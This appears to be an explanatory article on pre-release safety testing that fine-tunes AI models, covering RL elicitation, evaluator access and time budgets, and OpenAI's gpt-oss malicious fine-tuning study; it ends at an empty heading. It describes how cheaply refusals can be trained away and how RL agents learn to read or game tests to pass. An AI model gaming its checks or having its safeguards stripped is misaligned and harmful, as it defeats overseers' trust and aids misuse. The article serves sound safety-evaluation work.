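# Release schedules and the time needed for safety tests that fine-tune the model

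## Why a release test may include training the model

Before an AI company releases a new model to the public, its staff and sometimes outside organisations test the model for dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Specialists call these tests dangerous-capability evaluations. The results help the company decide whether to release the model, add safeguards first or hold it back. In most of these tests, the testers give the model questions and tasks and grade what it produces. In some, they train the model further in the dangerous skill before measuring it, because people who later get hold of the model could train it too. Training makes the test much slower. For skills that involve many steps, it can take weeks, but outside testers often receive a model only days before its launch.

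### Models, weights and training

A language model is a very large calculation that takes a text and produces a continuation. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. Using the model doesn't change its weights, however long the conversation, but fine-tuning does. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on data or tasks that the trainer chooses. It usually takes a small fraction of the computation used in the original training, which already covered most of the knowledge the new skill requires.

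In some fine-tuning, the trainer collects good answers, and the software shifts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce answers like them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a program grades the attempt, and the software shifts the weights towards whatever earned a high grade. This cycle often repeats many thousands of times. Because RL uses grades instead of example answers, it can teach a model to do things for which nobody has written out the right answer, provided that someone can check the result. OpenAI trains its reasoning models this way. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, these models learn through RL to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

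An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a terminal or a web browser, to work through a task in many steps. It issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. The software that links the model to its tools is called a harness or scaffold. Agentic RL is RL on tasks of this kind, and it is slow partly because the agent has to work through a long attempt before the result can be graded.

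Who can do such training depends on how the developer releases the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run or retrain them on their own machines. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, so the developer can watch how people use it, limit their access or withdraw it. Some companies also sell fine-tuning for closed models. The customer supplies the training data, and the provider trains and hosts a private version.

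### What prompting can miss

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Much of it requires no training. Testers can rewrite their instructions, give the model more time to reason, let it try a task repeatedly or build it a better harness. The harness alone can make a large difference. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, which announced a model launched on 18 November 2026, reports that the model scored 12.8 percent on the coding benchmark SWE-sweep in a harness called mini-SWE and 39.0 percent in Antigravity, Google's own coding platform. A tester who had used only mini-SWE would have seen about a third of the performance that the same weights reached in Antigravity.

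Developers can also supply a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. This lets testers measure skills that refusals would hide, but it is less useful for finding skills that the model would show only after more training. To find those, testers have to collect or build suitable tasks, fine-tune a copy of the model on them, and test the copy on other tasks that were kept out of the training. The difference between the copy's performance and the original's estimates how much capability a determined user could add. When the training step uses RL, this is called RL elicitation.

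Removing a model's refusals takes much less work than teaching it new skills. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which a small number of harmful examples was enough to undo a model's safety training, and in which an attacker could have the model write those examples itself. Methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge have failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Teaching a model a skill such as carrying out a long cyberattack is the part that makes a release schedule hard to meet.

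### The case for testing a fine-tuned version

Tse and Galeev work at Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and wrote the framework with staff of Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models. They argue that testers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced user could extract from it through fine-tuning. Its behavior on release day is a poor guide because users can easily remove its refusals, and the monitoring and account bans that help protect a closed model don't apply. They call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning a "necessary step" for open-weight release. The recommendation carries some weight because Z.AI would have to bear the cost of these tests.

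Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers by their means: ordinary users who rely on published tricks, skilled developers with one machine and public tools, professional teams capable of full fine-tuning, and actors with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. Most people who download a model will never retrain it, but a single capable team can strip its safeguards and publish the altered version for ordinary users to download. The developer cannot recall the original or correct the copies, whereas with a closed model it can at least partly repair a testing mistake after launch.

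The largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to fine-tune, so at the frontier the risk lies mainly with well-resourced actors, as Tse and colleagues concede. And if a retrained open model can do no more than existing tools offer cheaply, its release adds little danger, whatever its score. These points affect how much training a test should simulate and what its result should be compared with. They do not support testing only the released version, because only a test of the retrained model can show whether it can do more than existing tools.

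The case is weaker for a closed model, because users without access to the weights cannot retrain them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, testers match their elicitation to the access that users will have, "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". The policy also covers an existing model when OpenAI starts to allow fine-tuning of it, if earlier safety reports no longer fit. A fine-tuning service gives customers some of the same power as open weights. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) give GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud as an example. They regard fine-tuning access for evaluators as especially valuable both for such models and for open-weight models.

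It is less clear what a test that fine-tunes the model proves. Tse and colleagues expect tampering tests to give a tighter upper bound on what a model could do than prompting can. OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound, because techniques keep improving after the test. OpenAI's reading seems safer, because a short, weak fine-tuning run could reassure people more than it should. A successful run shows that the model can acquire the skill, but a failed run may only mean that the testers had too little time, poor tasks or too small a budget. An attacker with downloaded weights can keep trying for years.

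### Who runs the tests

Developers do most of the testing themselves. Only a few dozen outside organisations worldwide test models, by one estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a prominent nonprofit, measures what models can do as agents, among other things. Apollo Research is best known for tests of deceptive behaviour, and SecureBio tests knowledge and skills in biology. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, also test models before release.

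Third-party evaluators depend heavily on the companies' cooperation. As of September 2026, NPR found no law requiring third-party evaluations. That month, at a meeting with President Trump, the heads of several large AI companies signed a document promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but the promise was voluntary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan said that companies open their private models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". He attributed short testing windows and limited access to that dependence. A testing window here means the time between an evaluator's first working access to a model and the date its findings are due.

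Government testers can run into the same limits. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK institute could not properly check the final safeguard configuration for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said its own external testing campaigns had confirmed that the configuration blocked the serious attacks they had verified.

Evaluators need more cooperation from a company to retrain its model than to question it. Charnock and colleagues divide access into black-box (the evaluator sends prompts and reads outputs), grey-box (which includes fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data) and white-box (the evaluator can see all of the model's internals and control how training adjusts it). Evaluators often get only black-box access. Companies have some reason for caution, because a leaked training set for dangerous skills, or a record of which bypasses worked, would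 help attackers, and deep access can expose trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues think companies could manage most of these risks by letting evaluators fine-tune through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers.

Besides permission, evaluators would need enough time and a connection that allows many requests. Charnock and colleagues observe that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun failed tests, and that deeper forms of access generally take more time to use. Testers told Axios that they often share a single rate-limited connection with other testers and soon reach its limit. This is inconvenient for prompting and would severely hinder RL, which needs the model to make a great many attempts.

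### How often companies do it

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, compared the leading companies' practices in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025), a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. He found that only OpenAI had committed to testing task-specific versions, which are specially trained to show how far a model could go in a dangerous skill. He could not tell from the public reports whether OpenAI was keeping the commitment. One reader, whose team had helped start testing for dangerous skills in 2022, replied that everyone had then expected fine-tuning to become part of it, and was surprised and sad that it was "still not the norm".

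Another reader objected that the most capable version of a model does not yet exist at release, because users keep improving the scaffolds around it. The person who replied in the thread agreed, but pointed out that companies sometimes have specialised versions in-house and do not seem to test those either. Specialised versions have since become products. Google announced a "Neon for cyber" for trusted defenders alongside Neon. According to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, Google claims record results for it on several tests of finding and exploiting software flaws.

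Adler's comparison relies on what companies published, so it may have missed unpublished work, but other evidence from the period is consistent with it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists "full capability elicitation", which is meant to avoid underestimating what a model can do, among the elements that developers' policies share. Yet a forum review, *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all eliciting too little from their models and publishing too little for outsiders to judge how much this mattered. One clear exception came in August 2025, when OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss for dangerous skills. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes this work, and METR (2025) reviewed the method.

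Nobody seems to have repeated Adler's company-by-company comparison for 2026, so current practice has to be inferred from separate sources. In January, Charnock and colleagues still found that evaluators had inconsistent access and "days rather than weeks" to work in. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, keeps the principle that a single elicitation gives only a lower bound. It calls for "scalable" evaluations before each deployment, with expert testing and more expensive outside studies as additional evidence. In November, Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* described current practice as prompts, automated checks and red-teaming, in which people try to get round a model's safeguards. It reported that much of this work still happens inside the companies. Tse and colleagues were still arguing for tests that fine-tune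 the model that month, which suggests that such tests remain uncommon but doesn't show how many companies run them.

### The pace of releases

One reason is commercial. Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, an average of roughly 16 days between launches. It replaced Argon, which Google had introduced only on 1 October. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and 19 days later added an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

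A company can hold a finished model for months, test several at once, or reuse results when a new model differs little from the last, so these intervals do not measure the time available for testing. They do give an idea of how much a delay would disrupt a release schedule. A four-week delay to one model in Google's autumn sequence would have pushed it past the planned date of the next. OpenAI acknowledged the time pressure as early as April 2025, when it gave more frequent deployments as a reason to adopt evaluations that "work well for a faster cadence", with "periodic deeper dives" to check them. Automated sets of questions suit that arrangement, unlike training runs that someone has to design, debug and perhaps repeat for each new model.

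Companies increasingly sell models as agents, which makes these tests harder to fit into a release schedule. Google describes Neon as built for "long-running agent workflows", and dangerous skills of that kind take the longest to train and test.

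## The steps of an agentic training run and the time each takes

The most detailed public accounts of agentic RL come from teams that teach models ordinary skills, mostly programming. The training process is much the same for any skill, so these accounts give a fair idea of how long an elicitation run would take. One of them, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026), also resembles an outside safety test, because researchers at Surge AI trained a model from another company, Moonshot AI of China. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion weights, on 1,700 programming tasks using 64 GPUs. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line problems, rose from 67.4 to 82.0 percent. On SWE-Marathon, a set of 20 projects that can each take an agent hours, it went from one success to five.

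### Access, tasks and scoring

RL requires more than an ordinary chat connection, because the training software has to record the exact text that the model produced in each attempt, adjust the weights, and run the next attempts on the adjusted model. Anyone with downloaded weights can arrange this. Some companies also sell RL as a service, and *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists offerings from OpenAI, Amazon and the start-up Thinking Machines. For an unreleased closed model, an outside evaluator would need the developer to provide similar access before launch, with capacity for hundreds of simultaneous attempts. Contracts and security checks can come before the testing window opens. Any delay between getting access to question the model and getting access to train it shortens the window.

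The next step is to build the environments, each of which needs a task, a simulated computer for the agent to work on, and a program that scores the result. Experts built all 1,700 tasks that Mehta and colleagues used. Starting from public tasks avoids the need to write new ones but requires a lot of filtering. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) began with 21,336 programming tasks and kept 7,249. Among other checks, they ran each task's tests 50 times and removed tasks whose tests gave inconsistent results.

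Automation can take over some of this work. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a tool that builds programming environments together with their tests. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports spending about 3,500 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU working for an hour) and $2,800 in fees to other AI providers on generating tasks and environments. Safety testers also can't let an agent carry out a real attack to see whether it succeeds. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that ethics and cost often rule out testing a dangerous activity from start to finish, so testers have to choose stand-in tasks and argue that these reflect the real danger.

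The tasks must also suit the model's level. In the most common form of agentic RL, the model makes several attempts at each task, and the software compares each attempt's score with the average of its group. It then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. If every attempt in the group gets the same score, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from that task. With pass-or-fail scoring and eight attempts, the chance of such a wasted group is

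q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸

where q is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Mehta and colleagues calculate that this wastes 43 percent of groups when the model succeeds one time in ten, and 66 percent when it succeeds one time in twenty. A dangerous skill that a model barely has would fall in this range. Their remedy was partial credit: an attempt that met 3 of 12 requirements scored 0.25. Testers can also pick tasks of middling difficulty, but to find out which those are they need trial attempts by the model they are about to train. That part of the work has to wait for access.

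RL strengthens any behavior that earns a high score, including tricks that the testers never intended. *LEGO-RL* (2026) states that the training signal is only as trustworthy as the simulated computer and the scoring program. An agent that can read the tests, or pass them by breaking something else, may learn to do that instead of learning the intended skill. Mehta and colleagues hid the tests for the requested work and scored any attempt that damaged a protected function of the existing program as zero, even if it met every new requirement.

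Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes training a coding agent with 32 billion weights. The agent sometimes hit on a correct fix without noticing and went on to edit files at random. Rewarding such attempts taught it bad habits that could make the run collapse, so the team did not train on attempts that ran out of time or steps before the agent submitted its work.

Scoring programs also reject some correct answers. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), which describes an open-weight model from the company Prime Intellect, reports that the automatic checker rejected a noticeable share of correct mathematics answers, so a second model rechecked the rejections. To validate its web-search environment, Prime Intellect first trained a much smaller model in it. The small model's score rose, which showed that the environment could teach the skill. Such a trial takes little compute and can expose a faulty scoring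 program before the main run begins.

### Why the training is slow

In each training step, the model makes a batch of attempts, the attempts are scored, and the weights are adjusted one or more times. Mehta and colleagues used 128 attempts per step and Together AI used 512. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), on two models from the chip company Nvidia, reports batches of 1,024 for its agentic training. Each step builds on the weights from the previous steps, so the steps have to run one after another.

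A single attempt takes a long time because each command depends on the result of the last. Together AI cut attempts off after 20 minutes, and Nvidia allowed up to two hours. In *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote entire software projects from a description. With a model of 122 billion weights, an attempt took 1.93 hours on average. The 16 attempts in a group can't be compared until all have scores, so each group had to wait for its slowest attempt, which took 2.96 hours on average. With a model of 2.4 trillion weights, 61 percent of the groups with complete records needed at least four hours.

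Adjusting the weights takes a much smaller share of the time as tasks get longer. In *Libra* (2026), lengthening the model's text from about 1,000 to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) raised the time for the attempts from 30 seconds to 2,850, but the time for the adjustment only from 135 seconds to 527. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the simulated computers also add delays, since every attempt needs a fresh one. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) timed the training steps of a small coding agent. A normal step lasted 366 seconds, with only 54 percent spent on the model's writing and 15 percent on starting the environments. When some environments failed to start in time, the average rose to 513 seconds.

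More hardware shortens some parts of a training run. Extra GPUs let more attempts run in parallel and speed up the weight updates, and extra CPUs can host more environments. Neither does much to shorten a single long attempt, because its commands must run in order. *Heddle* (2026) measured a coding workload in which the slowest attempt took more than four times as long as the median. *WAR* (2026) warns that adding machines is not enough, because a few long attempts can leave most of them idle.

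Better scheduling recovers part of the lost time. By switching idle GPUs between running attempts and adjusting weights, Wang and colleagues completed 48 steps with their largest model in 75 hours, compared with 135 hours for a conventional system with a fixed division of the same hardware. Their system also starts new attempts before it has finished learning from the old ones, so a step with the smaller model took about 81 minutes even though the slowest attempt in a group lasted almost three hours on average. The drawback is that the model learns from attempts by slightly outdated versions of itself. Gao and colleagues found that allowing more outdated attempts sped up early progress but slightly delayed reaching a target score.

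### Failed runs and final measurement

A hardware fault usually delays a run by hours, because training can resume from the latest checkpoint. Gao and colleagues report only one failure in a week-long run on more than 3,000 GPUs. A run in which the model does not learn causes a much longer delay, because the team has to find the cause and start again. *INTELLECT-3* warns that small mismatches between the software that runs the model and the software that trains it can crash a run several days in. Together AI tried four other starting versions of its model, and none had improved after 100 rounds of training. It also tried two other task collections, which gave limited gains. *CodeGrep* (2026), a paper on a code-search agent, compared three versions of the agent's scoring rule in runs of about 27 hours each.

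Failures do not always take so much compute time. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, failed runs, pilots and calibration used only about 1,000 of the original study's 48,000 GPU-hours. But that study repeated one kind of experiment hundreds of times, and an evaluator with an unfamiliar model and new tasks is more likely to need a second run.

Chance affects the final comparison of the original model with the trained copy. When Mehta and colleagues ran the untrained Kimi model on one coding benchmark, it scored 26.5 percent, whereas the public leaderboard gave 31.0 percent for the same model and harness. Together AI averaged its final score over 16 repetitions. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) repeated the training itself five times, and the final scores averaged 55.3 with a standard deviation of 2.9 points.

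Repeated measurements can run at the same time, so more hardware shortens the total wait. But a single attempt at the longest benchmarks can last eight to ten hours, and somebody then has to read what the agents did, which can change how a score is interpreted. On the benchmark just mentioned, Mehta and colleagues found that the untrained model's median failed attempt still passed 86 percent of the tests for the requested work. A safety tester who saw such near misses on dangerous tasks could reasonably expect that a little training could turn them into successes.

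### A worked time budget

The total time is roughly

T = access + environments + runs × steps × time per step + measurement

Suppose that training access works from the first day and that a run takes 300 steps of 40 minutes each, or 8.3 days. If the first run fails and the second succeeds, the two runs, 10 days of work on the environments and 4 days of measurement take about 31 days in total. If the testers had already built and rehearsed the environments on an earlier model and needed only 2 days to adapt them, the total would be about 23 days, or about 14 if the first run succeeded.

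Both prepared versions fit in a 28-day window, which is about as long as the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers, but the unprepared version does not. None of the three fits in a 7-day window, because a single training run would take longer than that.

The numbers of days for environments and measurement are assumptions, but the training time can be checked against published reports. Besides the runs already described, *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) and *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) give training times for small agents on a single machine, and *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) gives a training time for a medium-sized agent on a large cluster.

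| Source | Model size (weights) | Hardware | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* | 4 and 9 billion | 6 GPUs | 20 to 24 hours |
| *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* | 7 billion | 4 A800 GPUs | 27 to 36 hours |
| *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* | 8 billion | 4 H200 GPUs | about 72 hours |
| *CodeGrep* | 14 billion | 8 B200 GPUs | about 27 hours |
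| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32 billion | 256 H100 GPUs | about 16 hours |
| Together AI | 32 billion | 64 H100 GPUs | 6 days |
| Wang and colleagues | 2.4 trillion | 192 multi-GPU machines | 75 hours for 48 steps |
| Gao and colleagues | hundreds of billions | more than 3,000 GPUs | 1 week |
| *INTELLECT-3* | more than 100 billion | 512 H200 GPUs | 2 months, with earlier training stages and trials |

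Most of these times cover one successful run and exclude the failed attempts before it. Run time is only loosely connected to hardware. Of the two runs with 32 billion weights, one had four times as many GPUs as the other and finished nine times faster, so differences in the tasks and methods must account for much of the gap.

The illustrative run takes 8.3 days, longer than most of the single runs in the table. Its 40 minutes per step are above the 25 reported for *INTELLECT-3* and close to Together AI's 43, if Together AI's six days cover only the 200 steps that the team mentions. Forty minutes is too short for tasks that last hours; the largest model in the table needed about 94 minutes per step. But the example's 300 steps are more than most of the large runs used, and Mehta and colleagues got their gains in 108. A run of 108 steps at 94 minutes each would take about 7 days, so the example's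 low step time and high step count largely cancel out. The totals for other run lengths, with everything else in the example unchanged, are as follows.

| Length of one run | Two runs, new environments | Two runs, prepared environments | One run, prepared environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 16 days | 8 days | 7 days |
| 3.1 days (48 steps of 94 minutes) | 20 days | 12 days | 9 days |
| 6 days | 26 days | 18 days | 12 days |
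| 8.3 days (the example) | 31 days | 23 days | 14 days |
| 19.6 days (300 steps of 94 minutes) | 53 days | 45 days | 26 days |

The example's estimate of 31 days is therefore somewhat high for a run like Together AI's, which would just fit into 28 days even with new environments, but it is far too low for a long run on tasks that take hours. A 7-day window is enough only if the run takes no more than a day, the environments are ready, the first run succeeds and access causes no delays.

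A tester with enough GPUs could start two runs at once. In the unprepared example, this would cut the total from 31 days to about 22. Running two at once helps if they use different settings and one of them works, but a flaw in the scoring program would spoil both.

Removing refusals is far quicker than Together AI's run, which took six days on 64 GPUs, or about 9,200 GPU-hours. Feng and colleagues report that removing refusals by RL took 1.33 to 1.83 GPU-hours in models with 3 to 8 billion weights.

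### What testers can prepare in advance

Preparing the environments is the longest task that testers can finish before the window opens. Prime Intellect packages each environment separately from the training software, so people can write and test it with any available model and then use it in training without changes. Testers can also rehearse the entire procedure on an older model, as OpenAI did with o4-mini before it fine-tuned gpt-oss. A rehearsal tests the scoring program, the simulated computers and the training settings together. In the example, this preparation saves 8 days. If it also prevents the failed run, it saves another 8.3 days, and the total time falls by more than half.

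Prepared environments go out of date. Tasks that were hard for last year's model may be too easy for a new one, and a model learns nothing from a task it always solves. Midway through their training, Golubev and colleagues dropped the tasks that their agent had never solved or had solved more than two-thirds of the time, which left 2,028 of the 7,249. An evaluator who expects a stronger model needs a reserve of harder tasks, and a day or two with the new model to sort them. The evaluator cannot start the training or measure the trained copy until the model arrives.

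### How much elicitation is enough

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that elicitation has no clear end point, because a longer run or a better set of tasks might always bring out a little more capability. It suggests aiming for the score that a model could reach with about as much fine-tuning, prompting and extra computation as a motivated bad actor would apply. As a precaution, testers could put in more effort than any likely attacker, but the paper considers this probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. It leaves the right amount as an open question.

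Training until the score stops rising would be simpler but unreliable, as published runs show. The scores of *INTELLECT-3* were still rising when its developers ended the run. The agent that Golubev and colleagues trained levelled off at about 32 percent on a standard coding benchmark, but it reached 39 percent after they let it work with longer texts, doubled the number of actions it could take and changed some training settings. The plateau was therefore due to the set-up rather than a limit of the model.

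Matching a bad actor's effort is more workable, though computing power is only one part of that effort. Among the potential misusers Tse and colleagues describe, a skilled developer with one machine could manage a run like *CodeGrep*'s, which used eight GPUs to train a model with 14 billion weights. Mehta and colleagues used 64 GPUs to retrain a trillion-weight model, which is more plausible for a professional team. Good tasks may be harder to get than GPUs. An attacker without 1,700 expert-built tasks might gain much less from the same hardware, while an AI company that already owns such tasks could reproduce months of an attacker's work fairly quickly. Training also gets faster after the test is over. Wang and colleagues' scheduling system alone cut training time from 135 hours to 75.

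Before the test, testers can decide which attacker to imitate and set the tasks, GPU-hours and number of runs to match. They can also measure the model during training, as *INTELLECT-3* did every 15 steps, and report how fast the score was still rising when time ran out. They can stop early if the trained copy reaches the dangerous level, but otherwise they have to use the whole budget, so a short testing window is most damaging when the model seems safe.

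## OpenAI's gpt-oss: fine-tuning for dangerous skills before release

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Its researchers had first fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and hacking. The paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* calls this "malicious fine-tuning". No other developer seems to have published as full an account of using reinforcement learning to bring out a model's capabilities before release.

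The larger model, which the researchers call simply gpt-oss, has 117 billion weights but uses only about 5 billion of them for each word fragment. It fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Many people could therefore run it.

### From rehearsal to release

The researchers first tried their method on o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that does about as well as gpt-oss on general tests of science and mathematics. OpenAI sent a draft of the paper, with the first o4-mini results, to METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang for outside review. It also gave them a description of the training data and, according to METR, transcripts of the fine-tuned o4-mini taking the tests. The reviewers questioned the researchers in a one-hour session and submitted recommendations. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss,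 taking those comments into account.

The rehearsal allowed the reviewers to criticise the method before OpenAI had settled its final runs. OpenAI also fine-tuned a near-final checkpoint instead of waiting for the finished model. The researchers judged the checkpoint's capabilities to be similar to those of the released version, but using it made the scores in the paper differ slightly from those in the model card.

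On 10 July 2025, the press expected OpenAI to release the model the following week. On 11 July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), he wrote that the team needed more time for safety tests and for a review of "high-risk areas", and that he did not know how long this would take. Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, explained the caution by saying "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that it could not be retired from service.

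OpenAI released the weights 25 days after the postponement. It has not said which tests took up the time, so it is unclear whether the fine-tuning runs contributed to the delay. The reviewers' recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days. That period would have fit within the 25 days, but the published accounts do not give the review's dates.

### The attacker OpenAI imitated

The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good RL software, the ability to collect training data on harmful skills, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They assumed this attacker could do a great deal of further training on gpt-oss but could not build an equally good model from scratch.

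This is a generous budget. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 GPUs to train gpt-oss-120b, which would cost about $4.2 million at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. An attacker with a few million dollars could therefore use nearly as much computation to retrain the model as OpenAI used to train it. Even $1 million would buy 500,000 GPU-hours, more than fifty times what Together AI used for its six-day coding run. However, this budget is the imagined attacker's, and OpenAI did not publish how many GPU-hours or days its own runs took.

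OpenAI used the same RL software as for its own reasoning models, which few attackers could match. But METR points out that the review excluded actors with more resources than the attacker it assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights.

OpenAI's policy on severe risks also tracks a third skill, AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research. The researchers did not train gpt-oss for it because they thought the model was far from a worrying level and that a little more training would hardly change this. They reasoned that the model's original training had already included many software and research tasks.

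The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. With some adjustment of the training settings, this did not reduce the model's general abilities. They then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity.

### Biology: higher scores, mostly from compliance and browsing

For biology, the researchers used RL to train the model with a web browser, so that it learned to alternate between reasoning and looking things up. They combined public and internal biology questions with browsing tasks from an earlier OpenAI product. In their first experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. To train that skill, they had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into published procedures for gpt-oss to find.

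They measured the result on four tests and compared it with the scores of human experts and of three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Task | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and the experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss and other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on obscure practical knowledge | 80% for the experts' most common answers, 63% for a strong individual | Between the two | About level with Kimi K2 |
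| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Level, within the margin of error |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below | Clearly above all three |

The released model scored zero on the free-response test because it refused to answer, whereas the fine-tuned version beat the experts. This is the largest change the study reports, but it is little evidence that the model gained new knowledge. The researchers attribute most of the improvement across the biology tests to removing refusals and using the browser. Targeted training on laboratory errors did not bring the model up to expert level on either troubleshooting test.

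The fine-tuned model did one point better than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and worse on the other three tests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

Two further checks suggested that the model's scores could not easily be raised much more. The researchers had the model answer the same question many times and took the most common answer, but this did not raise its scores. OpenAI had also removed some hazardous material and about half of several biology collections from the original training data. To examine the effect, the researchers removed refusals from o4-mini, which had kept its biology data, and found that gpt-oss did about as well. An attacker might therefore gain little by training gpt-oss on the missing biology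 texts. The researchers did not test this directly, and they list it among the things that might still have raised the scores.

### A comparison that changed during the tests

SecureBio also helped test the fine-tuned model, using four of its own biology tests. On average, the model scored about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. OpenAI adds that SecureBio found the fine-tuned model less reliable than o3 overall, and that the browsing software used with DeepSeek made the comparison somewhat uncertain.

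DeepSeek R1-0528 was the strongest open-weight model available when SecureBio did this work. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its tests, so OpenAI compared them with gpt-oss on its own tests and found that both were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. This mattered for the release because OpenAI wanted to know how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download. It would have added a modest amount if DeepSeek's model were the only alternative, but it added very little once the two newer models were available.

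The rival models' scores were probably too low as well, since OpenAI did not fine-tune those models or give them the same tools. A fair comparison would have made gpt-oss look less exceptional, which makes OpenAI's conclusion about added risk more cautious. But the researchers warn that if every developer checks only whether its model is much more dangerous than the last one, a series of small steps can take open-weight models to a dangerous level without any single release appearing to matter. They recommend also assessing the absolute level of risk.

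### Cybersecurity: gains within the margin of error

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, which are hacking-competition puzzles where the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. The training set included high-school and college-level challenges, and some with no assigned level. The researchers kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and used a separate public set, Cybench, to decide when to stop training.

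The agent had a web browser and a terminal with common hacking tools. Since solutions to many public challenges are online, an agent could have learned to look up the answers. To prevent this, the researchers had o3 search for websites with solutions and blocked those sites. They also blocked any page that contained the answer or, in most cases, the challenge's name, and they saw no cheating.

After training, the model did slightly better on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. It scored 3 percentage points below o3. The researchers also tested models on five "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an attacker has to chain several steps. No model, including o3, completed any of them without hints.

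Removing refusals and adding a browser had helped in biology but did little for cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss had never refused OpenAI's cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained agent did not try to use the browser in 74 percent of cases, and it found something that moved the task forward in only 4 percent. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent. The model misjudged how long commands would take, made errors with its tools, or abandoned a promising approach too early.

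The researchers then trained gpt-oss on successful solutions by a forerunner of o3, and they also let it propose several next steps and choose the best. Neither method added more than four percentage points. The researchers estimated that with repeated attempts alone, the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. An attacker searching downloaded software for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to break into a live network unnoticed probably could not.

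### What the reviewers could change

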